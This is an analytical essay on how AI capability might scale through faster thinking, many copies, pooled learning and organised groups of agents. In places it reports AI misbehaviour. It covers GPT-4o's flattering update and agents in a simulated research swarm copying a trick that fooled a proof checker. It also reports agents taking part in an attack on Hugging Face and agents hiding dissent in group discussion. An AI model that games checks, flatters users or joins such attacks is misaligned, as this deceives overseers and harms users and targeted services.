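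Drug development is at the other extreme. Suppose a programme takes ten years, of which two are thinking and eight are laboratory work and trials. If the thinking were 100 times faster, the programme would still take just over eight years, a speed-up of only about 1.25 times. These shares are illustrative, but the conclusion hardly depends on them, because even if an AI system designed a perfect drug in seconds, the trials would still take years.

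### The embodied bottleneck

Genewein and colleagues apply a similar argument to the progress of AI itself. If a system has to form new concepts from raw observations to become superintelligent, as Lerchner's abstraction barrier suggests, it must also test those concepts against the physical world. It could propose new laws of physics at digital speed, but confirming them would take as long as the chemical reactions, machinery and living organisms in its experiments required. They call this the "embodied bottleneck". It could limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of experimental science, however fast computers became.

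The bottleneck depends on how a system improves. A system that could improve through mathematics and software alone would not have to wait for biological experiments, though it might still have to wait for computer experiments, which can be long and expensive. But drug trials take years whether or not the abstraction barrier exists.

One reply is that better thinking can reduce the waiting. Genewein and colleagues suggest that more capable systems might propose better hypotheses and so need fewer experiments, and that simulations could replace some of the rest. Amdahl's formula doesn't account for this because it treats the waiting time as fixed. Suppose the eight years in the drug example consist of eight year-long experiments, run one after another. With the faster thinking, the programme would take about four years if the developers needed only four experiments. To make it nearly ten times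 faster, they would have to do without seven of the eight, which would cut the programme to about a year.

Faster thinking can help even when experiments are slow. While a one-year experiment runs, an AI instance that thinks 100 times faster than a person has the equivalent of a century to study earlier results and choose the next experiment. It could also identify independent experiments that laboratories could run at the same time. But extra thought about the same data has diminishing returns, and a simulation can replace an experiment only if it is accurate enough. Genewein and colleagues doubt that simulations of complex organisms over long periods can be. The argument that speed helps is therefore persuasive for the early stages of drug research, where chemists choose among thousands of compounds, but much weaker for the final trials, because measuring how many patients survive for five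 years takes at least five years.

### Whether insight is serial

Thinking itself may also have a bottleneck. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) argues that new insights come in sequence, because each one depends on understanding the last. More AI agents can divide up routine work, but they cannot work on the tenth insight before someone has had the ninth. Faster thinking shortens the whole sequence. If insight takes ten days of a 100-day project and the rest is routine thinking, a million copies might finish the routine part almost at once but still need ten days for the insights. A single instance that thought 100 times faster would finish the whole project in one day.

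Liang uses this idea to interpret a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is serial insight, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to tenfold, however many agents are used, so a century of progress takes at least ten years. Liang considers this a match for Amodei's forecast, but it fits only the ten-year end. Finishing in five years would require serial insight to make up no more than 5% of the work. The 90/10 split is an assumption, and Liang's model leaves out laboratory work, trials and regulatory approval.

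The formal model treats a task as a long list of decisions and calls a decision novel if the AI agent cannot predict what its human user wants. The user has to settle each novel decision and check the agent's work, so the human effort grows in proportion to the length of the task, even if better agents reduce the effort per decision. This is plausible for someone directing a software project, but it does not show that discoveries about nature must come one at a time, because those discoveries do not depend on learning what a user wants.

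Insight may not always be serial, because many researchers can try different approaches to the same problem, and the field can move on as soon as one succeeds. If success depends partly on luck, more independent attempts shorten the expected wait for each insight, although the insights still come in order. But copies of one system may all try the same few approaches, and would then gain less from their numbers. Liang's claim is most convincing where there is only one promising approach and each step takes long thought.

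The paper's own evidence comes almost entirely from the model. Liang simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and found that human effort grew almost exactly in proportion to their length. The simulations assume that each decision takes a fixed average amount of effort, which nearly guarantees this result, and Liang acknowledges that the simulations do not prove the model.

The real-world data come from other people's studies, mostly of AI tools from 2025 or earlier. In a randomised trial by METR, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed that it had made them 20% faster. Liang attributes the slowdown to the novelty of the tasks, but the trial did not measure novelty, and other explanations fit equally well. METR's follow-up in 2026 became unreliable because developers refused to work without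 AI. None of the studies compared running instances faster with running more of them, so none tested the claim about serial insight.

Of the things Liang says would refute the model, the most likely is an agent that learns during a task, as a new employee does. If the share of decisions that are novel fell in inverse proportion to the time already spent, human effort would grow only with the logarithm of the task's length. Each doubling of a long project's length would then add the same amount of human work.

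## Many copies that share what they learn

When an employee learns from experience, her employer still has to train the next one almost from scratch. A company with a trained AI model can run as many copies as its chips allow, and in principle every copy could use what any one of them has learned. AI companies already run large numbers of copies, but these share far less of what they learn than they could.

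### From one training run to many workers

Training produces a file of weights, and any suitable computer with the file can run the model. Once training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies, so the size of a training run gives a rough idea of how many copies the developer could run.

A model with N weights needs about 2N operations to process one token, because it does about one multiplication and one addition per weight. In training, calculating how to adjust the weights takes about 4N more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) therefore estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training takes 6N operations per token. *Closing the Loop* (2026) still uses this approximation, with N as the number of weights that the model applies to a token.

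Training on D tokens thus costs 6·N·D operations. If the developer spends the same number of operations on generating text, at 2N per token, the result is

6·N·D ÷ 2·N = 3·D tokens.

The size of the model cancels out. A training run on 20 trillion tokens uses enough compute to generate 60 trillion. If 10 tokens a second represent the work of one person, this amounts to

60 trillion tokens ÷ 10 tokens per second = 6 trillion seconds ≈ 190,000 years

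of work without a pause, or about 570,000 years of eight-hour days. If the training took 100 days, the same chips could run almost 700,000 instances at once.

The researcher Tom Davidson made a similar calculation for GPT-4, according to *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post that collects such estimates. He assumed that the chips used to train the model performed 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and that each token required 10¹² operations. This gives 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies that each write 10 tokens a second.

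Both calculations assume that the developer uses all its training chips to run the model, that the chips are as efficient at generating text as at training, and that one of the model's tokens is worth one of a person's. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the figure of 190,000 years.

| Assumption changed | Person-years |
|---|---|
| None | 190,000 |
| A person counts as 1.7 tokens a second, not 10 | 1,100,000 |
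| Chips reach 10% of their capacity in generation and 40% in training | 48,000 |
| The model needs ten times as many tokens as a person for the same work | 19,000 |
| The developer runs a model ten times larger on the same chips | 19,000 |
| Only 6% of the chips run AI workers | 11,000 |

Several of these changes could apply together. Lower efficiency, longer reasoning and the 6% share would leave fewer than 300 person-years.

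Long reasoning already greatly reduces how much human work a given number of tokens can cover. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, puts GPT-5's typical use at 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, 60 trillion tokens would cover 60 million to 600 million hours of human work, or 30,000 to 300,000 working years of 2,000 hours. If 10 tokens counted as one second of human work, the same tokens would cover about 830,000 working years.

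Long texts require computation that the 2N figure doesn't include, because the model processes each new token using all the earlier tokens in its working text. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this extra computation equals 2N once the text has about 12 times as many tokens as the model has values to represent each token. For a model with 10,000 such values, a text of 120,000 tokens would double the computation needed for each new token. Newer designs can reduce the extra computation.

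A larger model means fewer copies only if the stock of chips stays the same. Davidson assumed that each new generation of GPT would have ten times as many weights and train on ten times as much data. Training would then need 100 times as much compute, and each token would need ten times as much, so ten times as many copies could run, reaching 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. OpenAI does not seem to have scaled its models this way. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token, fewer than the 500 billion Davidson assumed for GPT-4.

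The 6N approximation also fits only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to the results. *sGPO* (2026) counts about 10N operations per token for one such method: 2N to generate the attempt, 2N to compare it with a reference model and 6N to adjust the weights. The compute used for each token in this training could later generate five tokens, instead of the three implied by 6N.

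Chips have other uses as well. Epoch AI estimates that about 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models and the rest to training and experiments. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, expected a leading company to use about 6% of its compute in 2027 to run AI researchers and, by the end of that year, 35% for their experiments. More researchers would be of little use without chips to test their ideas on. Much of the world's AI compute is used outside the leading companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Smaller developers and systems for video, biology or product recommendations probably use a large part of it.

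Memory also limits the number of instances, because each one needs room for the text it is working on. Dean gives the example of a future chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion weights would take up 5 terabytes, and about 11 would be available for working text, enough for 440 instances with 20,000 tokens each. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 instances at 45 tokens a second each. The operator could instead trade numbers for speed and run 1,000 instances, each 30 times faster.

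Epoch AI started from actual use instead of a training run, estimating that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, that output was equivalent to 80 million workers. A second method, based on token counts from METR's tasks, gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million employees. Dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the brain's, 10¹⁵ operations a second, gives only about 100,000 workers. All these equivalences hold only for tasks that GPT-5 could do, and it could not have replaced 7 million people in their jobs.

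### How fast the number of AI workers grows

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year. They multiply two trends: the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. As evidence for the fall in cost, they note that GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, while a model that did better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04 in early 2025.

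The tenfold fall accounts for most of the result but is the less well supported of the two inputs. A price can drop because a seller accepts a smaller profit or because chips become cheaper, and MacAskill and Moorhouse already count cheaper chips in the growth of computing power. They also give a theoretical argument for the fall: effective compute for training grows about tenfold a year, and doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model of fixed ability.

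However, in a footnote, they derive a weaker relation for language models. Developers usually scale a model's size and its training data together. If better methods let a developer make a model X times smaller and train it on X times less data, running it takes X times less compute, but training it takes X² times less. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would then correspond to only a √10 ≈ 3.2-fold gain in running efficiency. With this factor, the AI population would grow 3.2 × 2.5 = 8-fold a year.

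Genewein and colleagues make a more cautious estimate of a related quantity, the compute cost of a fixed AI workload. They expect it to fall at least 4-fold a year even if investment in chips stops growing. Their estimate combines the growth rates for hardware and algorithms given earlier, except that the algorithmic rate comes from the cost of running models whose weights are public. Customer prices have fallen faster, 5- to 13-fold a year depending on the study, but Genewein and colleagues attribute part of that to competition and better use of the chips. If spending also kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the number of instances a developer could run would grow about as fast as effective compute.

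| Estimate | Gain in efficiency | Growth in computing power | Instances of fixed ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10 | 2.5 | 25 times a year |
| The same, with the weaker relation in their footnote | 3.2 | 2.5 | 8 times a year |
| Genewein and colleagues, constant spending | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5, rounded down to 4 |
| Genewein and colleagues, spending up 2.5-fold a year | 3 | 3.75 | 11.25, rounded down to 10 |

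After three years, growth of 25 times a year multiplies the number of instances by almost 16,000, while growth of 8 times a year multiplies it by about 500. Even the lowest rate in the table would far exceed the growth of worldwide human research effort, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at less than 5% a year. If costs fell 4-fold each year, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

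In all four rows, the ability of each instance stays fixed and developers use every gain to run more instances. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this understates the growth in research effort, because a developer could run fewer but more capable models, and would do so where that was more productive. Genewein and colleagues suggest the numbers could be lower, because more advanced systems may need much more compute and much useful work may require such systems. In cybersecurity, for example, cheaper AI would lead both attackers and defenders to use more of it, and neither could rely on last year's model. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect slower growth over a whole decade, because training runs will meet limits on power and chips. In their conservative scenario, growth averages just over tenfold a year.

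### Copying a trained mind

Nobody can copy a person's memory into another brain. A surgeon can teach and write textbooks, but each of her students still needs years of practice. An AI system consists of digital data, so its owner can copy all of it without loss. Genewein and colleagues distinguish the system's code, which they compare to DNA, from its memory state, which corresponds to a lifetime's experience. In a current language model, the memory state would include the text of the task so far and any notes from earlier tasks.

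Copying is also fast. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second could transfer it in less than two minutes. An accounting firm could let one instance spend months on a client's books, start 500 copies of it in the week before the audit, and stop them afterwards. The firm would not have to train any of the copies, though 500 might not do better work than one. It could also save the instance before a risky change and restore it if something went wrong.

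Copying transfers only what the original has learned up to that moment. After that, the copies work on different tasks and learn different things. To keep them all up to date, their owner needs a way to pool what they learn.

### How instances could pool experience

The simplest way for copies to share what they learn is to keep shared records. If one instance spends two hours finding out why a program crashes and records the cause and the fix in a database, a thousand others can find the note when they meet the same problem and read it in seconds. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, in which books, proofs and tools save later generations from working everything out again. But people have to condense what they know into words, which others then spend hours reading. An AI instance can store its complete inputs and outputs, and a developer can train other instances on them.

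Instances with identical weights can also share the learning itself. During training, a developer measures how far a model's output is from the desired output, a number called the loss. For each weight, the chips then calculate the gradient, meaning how much the loss would rise if the weight increased slightly. Suppose four instances learn together. For a single weight, one joint update would go as follows:

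1. All four instances start with the same value, 0.50.
2. Each instance works on its own tasks, and the system calculates its loss.
3. The four gradients for this weight turn out to be 0.4, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3.
4. The instances send these numbers to one another, and their average is 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2.
5. The system moves the weight against the average gradient, by a step size of, say, 0.1. The new value is 0.50 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48.
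6. All four instances adopt 0.48 and continue from there.

Every other weight is updated in the same way at the same time. Because the average of the four gradients is also the gradient of the average loss, the update is exactly the one that a single instance would have made after doing all four sets of tasks. Each instance therefore learns from tasks it never did. Averaging can also cancel part of what an instance would have learned from its own tasks. The third instance's experience alone would have raised the weight to 0.51, but the other three gradients outweighed its own.

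Developers already train large models in this way, with thousands of chips that each process part of the data. The chips have to exchange a lot of information, since the gradients for a 70-billion-weight model can take up as much space as the model itself. Averaging over more data makes each update more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues put the best amount at roughly 1 to 2 million tokens per update for the largest models they could train in 2020. If each instance contributed 10,000 tokens, 200 instances would supply 2 million. A million instances would not learn 5,000 times faster than 200, because the updates still have to happen one after another.

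### What deployed systems do

The language models that companies offer to the public mostly do not learn in this way while they work. Genewein and colleagues describe the standard model of 2026 as one whose weights no longer change after training. An instance can still use what is in its working text and look things up.

Memory stores make up for part of this. In 2024, OpenAI began adding a memory to ChatGPT that saves facts about a user and supplies them in later conversations. Such a memory usually belongs to one user or organisation, so what an instance learns with one customer does not help the next. A memory can record that a customer prefers short answers, but a skill that takes thousands of attempts to acquire is hard to write down.

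Companies can also use conversations and user ratings to train their next model. This pools experience from many users, but in batches. A lesson from one conversation reaches other users only if the company selects it for training and releases the new model, which can take months. Many business customers do not allow their data to be used this way.

Google's phone keyboard comes closer to the joint update described above. In 2017 Google announced that each phone would improve a small prediction model using what its owner typed, then send only the changes in the model to a server, which would average them and return a better model to everyone. So the method has worked outside the laboratory, although predicting the next word is a far simpler task than learning a profession.

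Current models lack continual learning, in which a system keeps improving from its work without losing older abilities. Genewein and colleagues list it among the features researchers are still trying to add, and they expect an AGI-level system to have it. If they are right, we can infer little from the frozen weights of current models about how AGI would learn. Epoch AI adds that millions of AI workers who learned on the job and shared what they learned could pick up missing skills very quickly.

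### Obstacles to shared learning

Neural networks tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones, because many skills depend on the same weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss is (w − 1)² on an old task and (w + 1)² on a new one. After training on the old task, w is 1 and the loss on that task is zero. Training on the new task alone then moves w to −1, which raises the loss on the old task to 4. Training on both together would move w to 0, with a loss of 1 on each. A real model has billions of weights and can often find values that suit both tasks, but only if the training takes the old task into account in some way.

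To preserve old skills, developers can mix old examples into the new training, but this takes extra compute and requires them to keep the old data. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another method in 2017, which makes it harder to change the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. This leaves less room for new skills, and the conflict grows with the number of tasks. Pooling lessons from a million instances would make the problem harder because the lessons would come from a million different jobs, but it would also help because some of those instances would still be practising the old skills.

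Privacy limits what instances may share. If an AI system works for two competing law firms, neither will want its files used to help the other, and a model that trains on confidential text can later repeat parts of it. Sending gradients instead of documents only partly solves this, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the original images or text from the gradients, as Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019. Averaging over many users and adding random noise make reconstruction harder, but the noise also makes learning less accurate. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping what the system learns from each customer separate, but loses most of the benefit of pooling.

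Faults can spread among copies as easily as skills. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Pooled learning is meant to let a model learn from its users, but part of what this model learned was to please them. Shared records can also spread faults without any retraining, as when agents copied a cheating trick in the case study mentioned earlier.

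Digital copying also makes a fault easier to repair. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days and restored the previous version, whereas an employer cannot undo the bad training of a thousand employees. But someone has to notice the fault first, and restoring the weights does not undo what the instances did in the meantime. Variety gives a human workforce some protection, since one physician will often notice another's mistake. Identical copies are likely to make the same mistake and to overlook it in one another's work.

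Genewein and colleagues, citing 2021 work by Pedro Ortega and colleagues, mention a further weakness of learning to act from someone else's experience. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. In the records of her choices, the prize is always behind the opened door, so an AI system that learns from them may conclude that opening a door is enough to find the prize. When the system chooses for itself, without knowing what the expert knew, it will be right half the time. Similarly, a treatment can look harmful in medical records because physicians gave it mainly to patients who seemed very ill, and did not write down why they seemed so.

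This weakness matters most when AI learns from people, whose records leave out much of what they saw and knew. AI copies can record everything they read and every result they receive, so a copy that learns from a complete log is misled by fewer hidden causes. But even a complete log contains only the results of actions that were taken. If all the copies choose the same treatment, they can't learn from even a million records how the patients would have done on another one. Some copies would have to try the other treatment to find out.

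## What large groups of AI systems could do together

A company with enough chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies of an AI system still has to organise them. Otherwise, the copies might all start on the same part of a problem. Whether a group could pass human level even if no single system did therefore depends on how its members work together.

### How a group can exceed its members

A group of AI instances can handle more material than a single instance can. If a legal archive contains 20 million tokens and one instance can work with 1 million at a time, twenty-five instances could each read part of the archive and report what they find. This works well when each part makes sense separately, but the group could miss a contradiction between a letter in the first part and a contract in the last, because no instance reads both.

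Members of a group can also specialise. A developer could train one instance in contract law and another in accounting, then copy each as often as the work required. Members of most current groups specialise only superficially, because they are usually the same general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues therefore attribute many of these groups' gains to parallel work. Human groups also benefit from members who know different things and think differently, and it is unclear how much of this benefit a group of copies of one model can get.

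Checking can matter even more than speed on a long project. Suppose a project has 100 steps and an agent makes a fatal mistake in 1% of them. Its probability of completing the project is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a second agent checks each step and catches 80% of the mistakes, the error rate falls to 0.2% and the probability of success rises to 82%. A third agent that caught 80% of the remaining mistakes would raise it to 96%. But if the third agent is a copy of the second and overlooks the same mistakes, the probability stays at 82%.

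A sufficiently integrated group, such as a fully automated corporation, might count as an agent with views and goals of its own. Genewein and colleagues take this idea from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose work shows how a group's view can differ from that of most of its members. Suppose three AI instances must decide whether to approve a drug, which has to be both safe and effective. One rates it safe and effective, another safe but ineffective, and the third effective but unsafe. Two of the three would therefore reject it. But if they vote on safety and effectiveness separately, the drug wins a majority on each, so the group approves it. A developer who had tested each instance alone might not expect this decision.

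### Managers and markets

In a directed organisation, a manager assigns tasks and decides what to do with the results. Human managers can't read everything their staff write. If 1,000 workers each submit a report of 1,000 tokens, the reports come to about 750,000 words, which would take a person 52 hours to read. An AI model with a context window of a million tokens could barely fit them all, though it would need some of that space for its own reasoning.

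An AI organisation could therefore have fewer levels of management. An organisation of a million workers needs six levels of managers if each manager can supervise ten workers, but only two if each can supervise 1,000. Managers at each level usually summarise what they hear before passing it on, so less information gets lost when there are fewer levels. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could, in a fairly literal sense, talk to every employee. But a manager that has read 1,000 reports may still miss the one that matters, and if it misunderstands the problem, the whole organisation may work on the wrong thing.

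In a market, AI services with different owners trade with one another, and no manager needs to know the whole plan. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices carry knowledge that no central planner could collect. For example, if a factory fire makes chips scarce, the price of computing rises and each service cuts its least valuable uses of computing, even if it has no information about the fire. Qi, Su and colleagues explore economic interaction between agents in *Economy of Minds* (2026). Genewein and colleagues think that auctions and price signals could coordinate vast numbers of AI systems and might solve problems in ways that no participant understands.

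But using a market takes effort. A buyer has to find a seller, agree on terms and check the work, and Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly to avoid this effort. Cheap AI could make negotiation easier, which would favour markets, but it could also make supervision easier, which would favour large organisations. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger. Different kinds of work may well suit different arrangements, as they do among people.

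Many groups would fall somewhere between the two. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* classifies groups by whether they have one leader or several, whether one person or several give them instructions, and whether their members come from one AI company or several. The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face all came from one company but had several leaders, which emerged almost entirely because of the information they had found and shared.

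Until recently, people designed most of the structure of groups of AI agents. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to achieve goals together. The agents then choose a structure to fit the task. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected people to spend years working out how to organise AI agents. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, he writes that he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work too. His evidence is mostly his own experience with recent products, so it shows that groups that organise themselves can function, but not how well they would do compared with a carefully designed organisation.

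### Reinvesting the savings from specialisation

A group might also improve itself through specialisation. Specialists do the same work with less computing power, the group can use the computing power saved to run more agents, and a larger group has room for specialities that a smaller one could not support. Genewein and colleagues call this cooperative self-improvement and count it as a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to produce more capable AI, which then helps more. They make a comparison with Einstein, who could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every physics book of his time.

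Suppose a company has enough compute for 1,000 agents, and specialisation lets 800 of them do the work of all 1,000. If the company assigns the other 200 to new work at the same efficiency, total output rises to 1.25 times its original level. If every further round of specialisation also saved 20%, output would triple after five rounds. If the savings instead halved each time, to 10%, 5% and so on, output would never exceed about 1.54 times its original level. The total gain therefore depends mainly on whether each round makes the next one easier to find.

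This differs from adding agents, because the computing budget in the example doesn't grow. Coordination could still use up the savings, since each new speciality creates another group of agents that must explain its results to the rest. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the mechanism will be important for AI. It has probably played only a small part so far, because current groups specialise only superficially.

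### Why copies add less than their number suggests

If a hundred people estimate the cost of a bridge, some will guess too high and others too low, and their average will usually be more accurate than a typical estimate. A hundred copies of one AI model will gain less from averaging, because their errors tend to go in the same direction. If the model learned from records that leave out the cost of delays, every copy may guess too low.

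Suppose each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two instances have a correlation ρ. The average of n estimates then has an error variance of

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent instances that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ is zero, m equals n. If ρ is positive, m can never exceed 1/ρ, however large n becomes.

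| Instances | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

At ρ = 0.1, averaging the estimates of a million instances is therefore no more accurate than averaging ten independent ones. If a single estimate of the bridge's cost is typically off by 10%, averaging a hundred independent estimates reduces the error to 1%, but with correlated copies the error stays above 3% however many are averaged. Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one village, who tend to resemble one another.

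Reducing the correlation can therefore help much more than adding copies. If a company cut ρ from 0.1 to 0.05, the limit would rise from 10 to 20. Increasing the number of copies from a hundred to a million at the original ρ would add less than one independent estimate. The company could lower ρ by using models from different developers or giving the instances different evidence. Different instructions might also help, but they would not correct a mistake that comes from the training data.

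The formula applies when a group combines several judgements of the same thing, such as forecasts of an election or grades for an essay, but not when instances do different jobs. A million copies that each answer a different customer's question still answer a million questions, though they may all make the same kinds of mistake.

Nor does the formula apply to a search for an answer that can be checked. If an instance has a probability p of finding a valid proof, the probability that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

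1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 63% with a thousand attempts and more than 99% with five thousand. The checker rejects the failed attempts, which would easily outnumber the correct ones if the system chose an answer by vote instead.

Correlation still matters in a search, because adding copies can turn up a rare idea but not one that no copy would ever have. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half. A thousand copies making one attempt each would solve almost every problem in the first half and none in the second. If each attempt instead had a 0.5% chance on every problem, which is the same average, a thousand attempts would solve more than 99% of the whole set.

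The checker must also be very reliable. If one attempt in a million is correct and the checker wrongly accepts one wrong answer in 10,000, only about 1% of the accepted answers will be correct. Making more attempts doesn't raise this percentage, so a large group can gain more from a better checker than from additional agents.

### Experiments with groups of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with groups on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It tested four kinds of group: agents that worked separately, agents under a central coordinator, agents that communicated directly, and a hybrid of the last two. The researchers standardised tools, instructions and compute across all 260 configurations, so that a group could not outperform a single agent simply by using more compute.

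More capable models did better on average in all five arrangements, but a group could do worse than a single agent if its organisation did not suit the task. The study's first version, which covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks, reported these changes relative to a single agent:

| Task | Organisation | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | Central coordinator | +81% |
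| Searching the web | Direct communication | +9% |
| Searching the web | Central coordinator | +0.2% |
| Planning how to make objects in Minecraft | All four kinds of group | −39% to −70% |

The percentages are relative, so a rise in the success rate from 30% to 33% would count as +10%. The pattern makes sense because one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs, but in the Minecraft task each step changes what materials are available for the next. Agents that divide the Minecraft plan must therefore spend part of their limited budget on messages about what has changed, which a single agent would not need.

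The first version also found that coordination brought little benefit, or did harm, once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. This finding may apply to human-level systems, since they would solve many tasks alone, but it is weak evidence about projects that need a thousand workers, such as designing an aircraft, because the benchmarks consist of tasks that one agent can at least attempt. The tests also fixed the computing budget, so they did not measure the main attraction of a large group, which is that its owner can add more compute.

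In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), Chen Qian and colleagues connected agents in networks, some with more than a thousand agents, and had them pass on and improve one another's solutions. As the networks grew, performance rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Irregular networks did better than regular ones. A thousand agents can therefore collaborate, but on these tasks most of the benefit came well before the networks reached that size.

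Group size also affects efficiency. The software engineer Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to talk to. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for a similar effect among AI agents that built web applications. Total token use kept growing with group size, but use per agent fell until the group had about eight members and then rose. These figures do not account for the quality of the applications, so a larger group might still be worth the extra tokens.

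*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) suggests deciding how many agents to use the way economists analyze the size of a firm, by comparing what one more agent adds with what it costs. The best number would change with the price of computing. If an extra agent saves a day and costs $10,000 to run, few companies would use it, but many would if it cost $10.

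Experiments on large projects have had mixed results. Wilson Lin of Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, describes one in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. A large group of agents built a web browser from scratch, which showed that the approach could work, but the browser was far from polished. Cursor later had a redesigned group rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation alone, a task the earlier group had struggled with. This kind of task suits a group fairly well because different agents can write different parts and a computer can test much of the result, but the parts need a consistent design to fit together.

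The most striking success is in mathematics. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous problem in a few days. If the work took three days, that would equal about 80 years of running time for a single agent. Understanding AI compares this with the introduction of reasoning models in 2024, which gave better answers when they used more computing power to think. Using groups of agents may be another way to turn computing power into ability. But one success doesn't show how much of the result came from the number of agents, and how much from the ability of each agent or the total computing power. To find out, researchers would need to give the same total computing power to ten agents, or to one, and compare the results.

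In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that adding more agents brings only a small gain. He accepts that parallel agents can solve many problems sooner, but finds that on harder problems the benefit of extra agents diminishes very quickly and may stop altogether. He objects that some forecasts of runaway AI progress assume much larger gains than experiments have found, and that the difference becomes enormous when extrapolated from a hundred agents to a billion. He admits that there have been few experiments. His argument is strong against anyone who assumes that a billion copies would have a billion times the research ability of one, but it is weaker as a prediction because developers have only recently begun to train models to work together. The economist Noah Smith, who republished the essay, also doubts how much the question matters while individual models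 keep improving.

The alternative to a larger group is often to let one agent think for longer. A single agent can build on everything it has already worked out until its reasoning no longer fits into its working text. It must then compress the earlier part and may lose something important. Ord guesses that further thinking is somewhat less useful after that, so a larger group may become competitive after many millions of tokens. But agents in a group also have to summarise their reasoning to cooperate. If ten agents each fill 900,000 tokens of a million-token limit with their own reasoning, each has room for only 100,000 tokens from the others, or about 1% of what they wrote.

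### How mistakes and norms spread

Communication can spread bad ideas through a group as well as good ones. *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026), the study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues mentioned earlier, describes how agents at a simulated mathematics conference copied a trick that fooled a proof checker. According to Genewein and colleagues, the cheating began when the agents struggled with the harder problems.

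Some agents objected, although nobody had given them that role. They pointed out the cheating to the others, tried to alert the organisers of the conference and eventually staged a boycott. This did not stop the cheating, because they had no way to punish the cheats or to reach the people running the experiment. Paglieri and colleagues think the agents could have contained the cheating with these powers. This is plausible, but a single case study can't show how often agents would object, or whether they would use the power to punish fairly, since a mistaken majority could also use it to silence a member who is right.

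Agents may also hide their doubts. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes an experiment on "pluralistic ignorance", in which members of a group privately reject a policy but go along with it in public because they think the others support it. The experimenters gave each agent an opinion and asked for it in private. They then held two rounds of discussion. Eight randomly chosen agents spoke in each round, and each could read everything said before. The experimenters then added a message in which a participant admitted to serious concerns and asked whether anyone else felt the same. They ran two more rounds, with ten speakers in each, to see whether the hidden dissenters would speak openly.

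Agreement in a discussion among AI agents can be a poor guide to what the agents would say in private. This worsens the problem of correlated judgements for a group that averages them, since later speakers partly repeat earlier ones. An organiser can reduce the problem by collecting every agent's judgement before the discussion starts. This would preserve any real differences between the agents, but copies that share a mistake from training would still make it.

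## Making each system more capable

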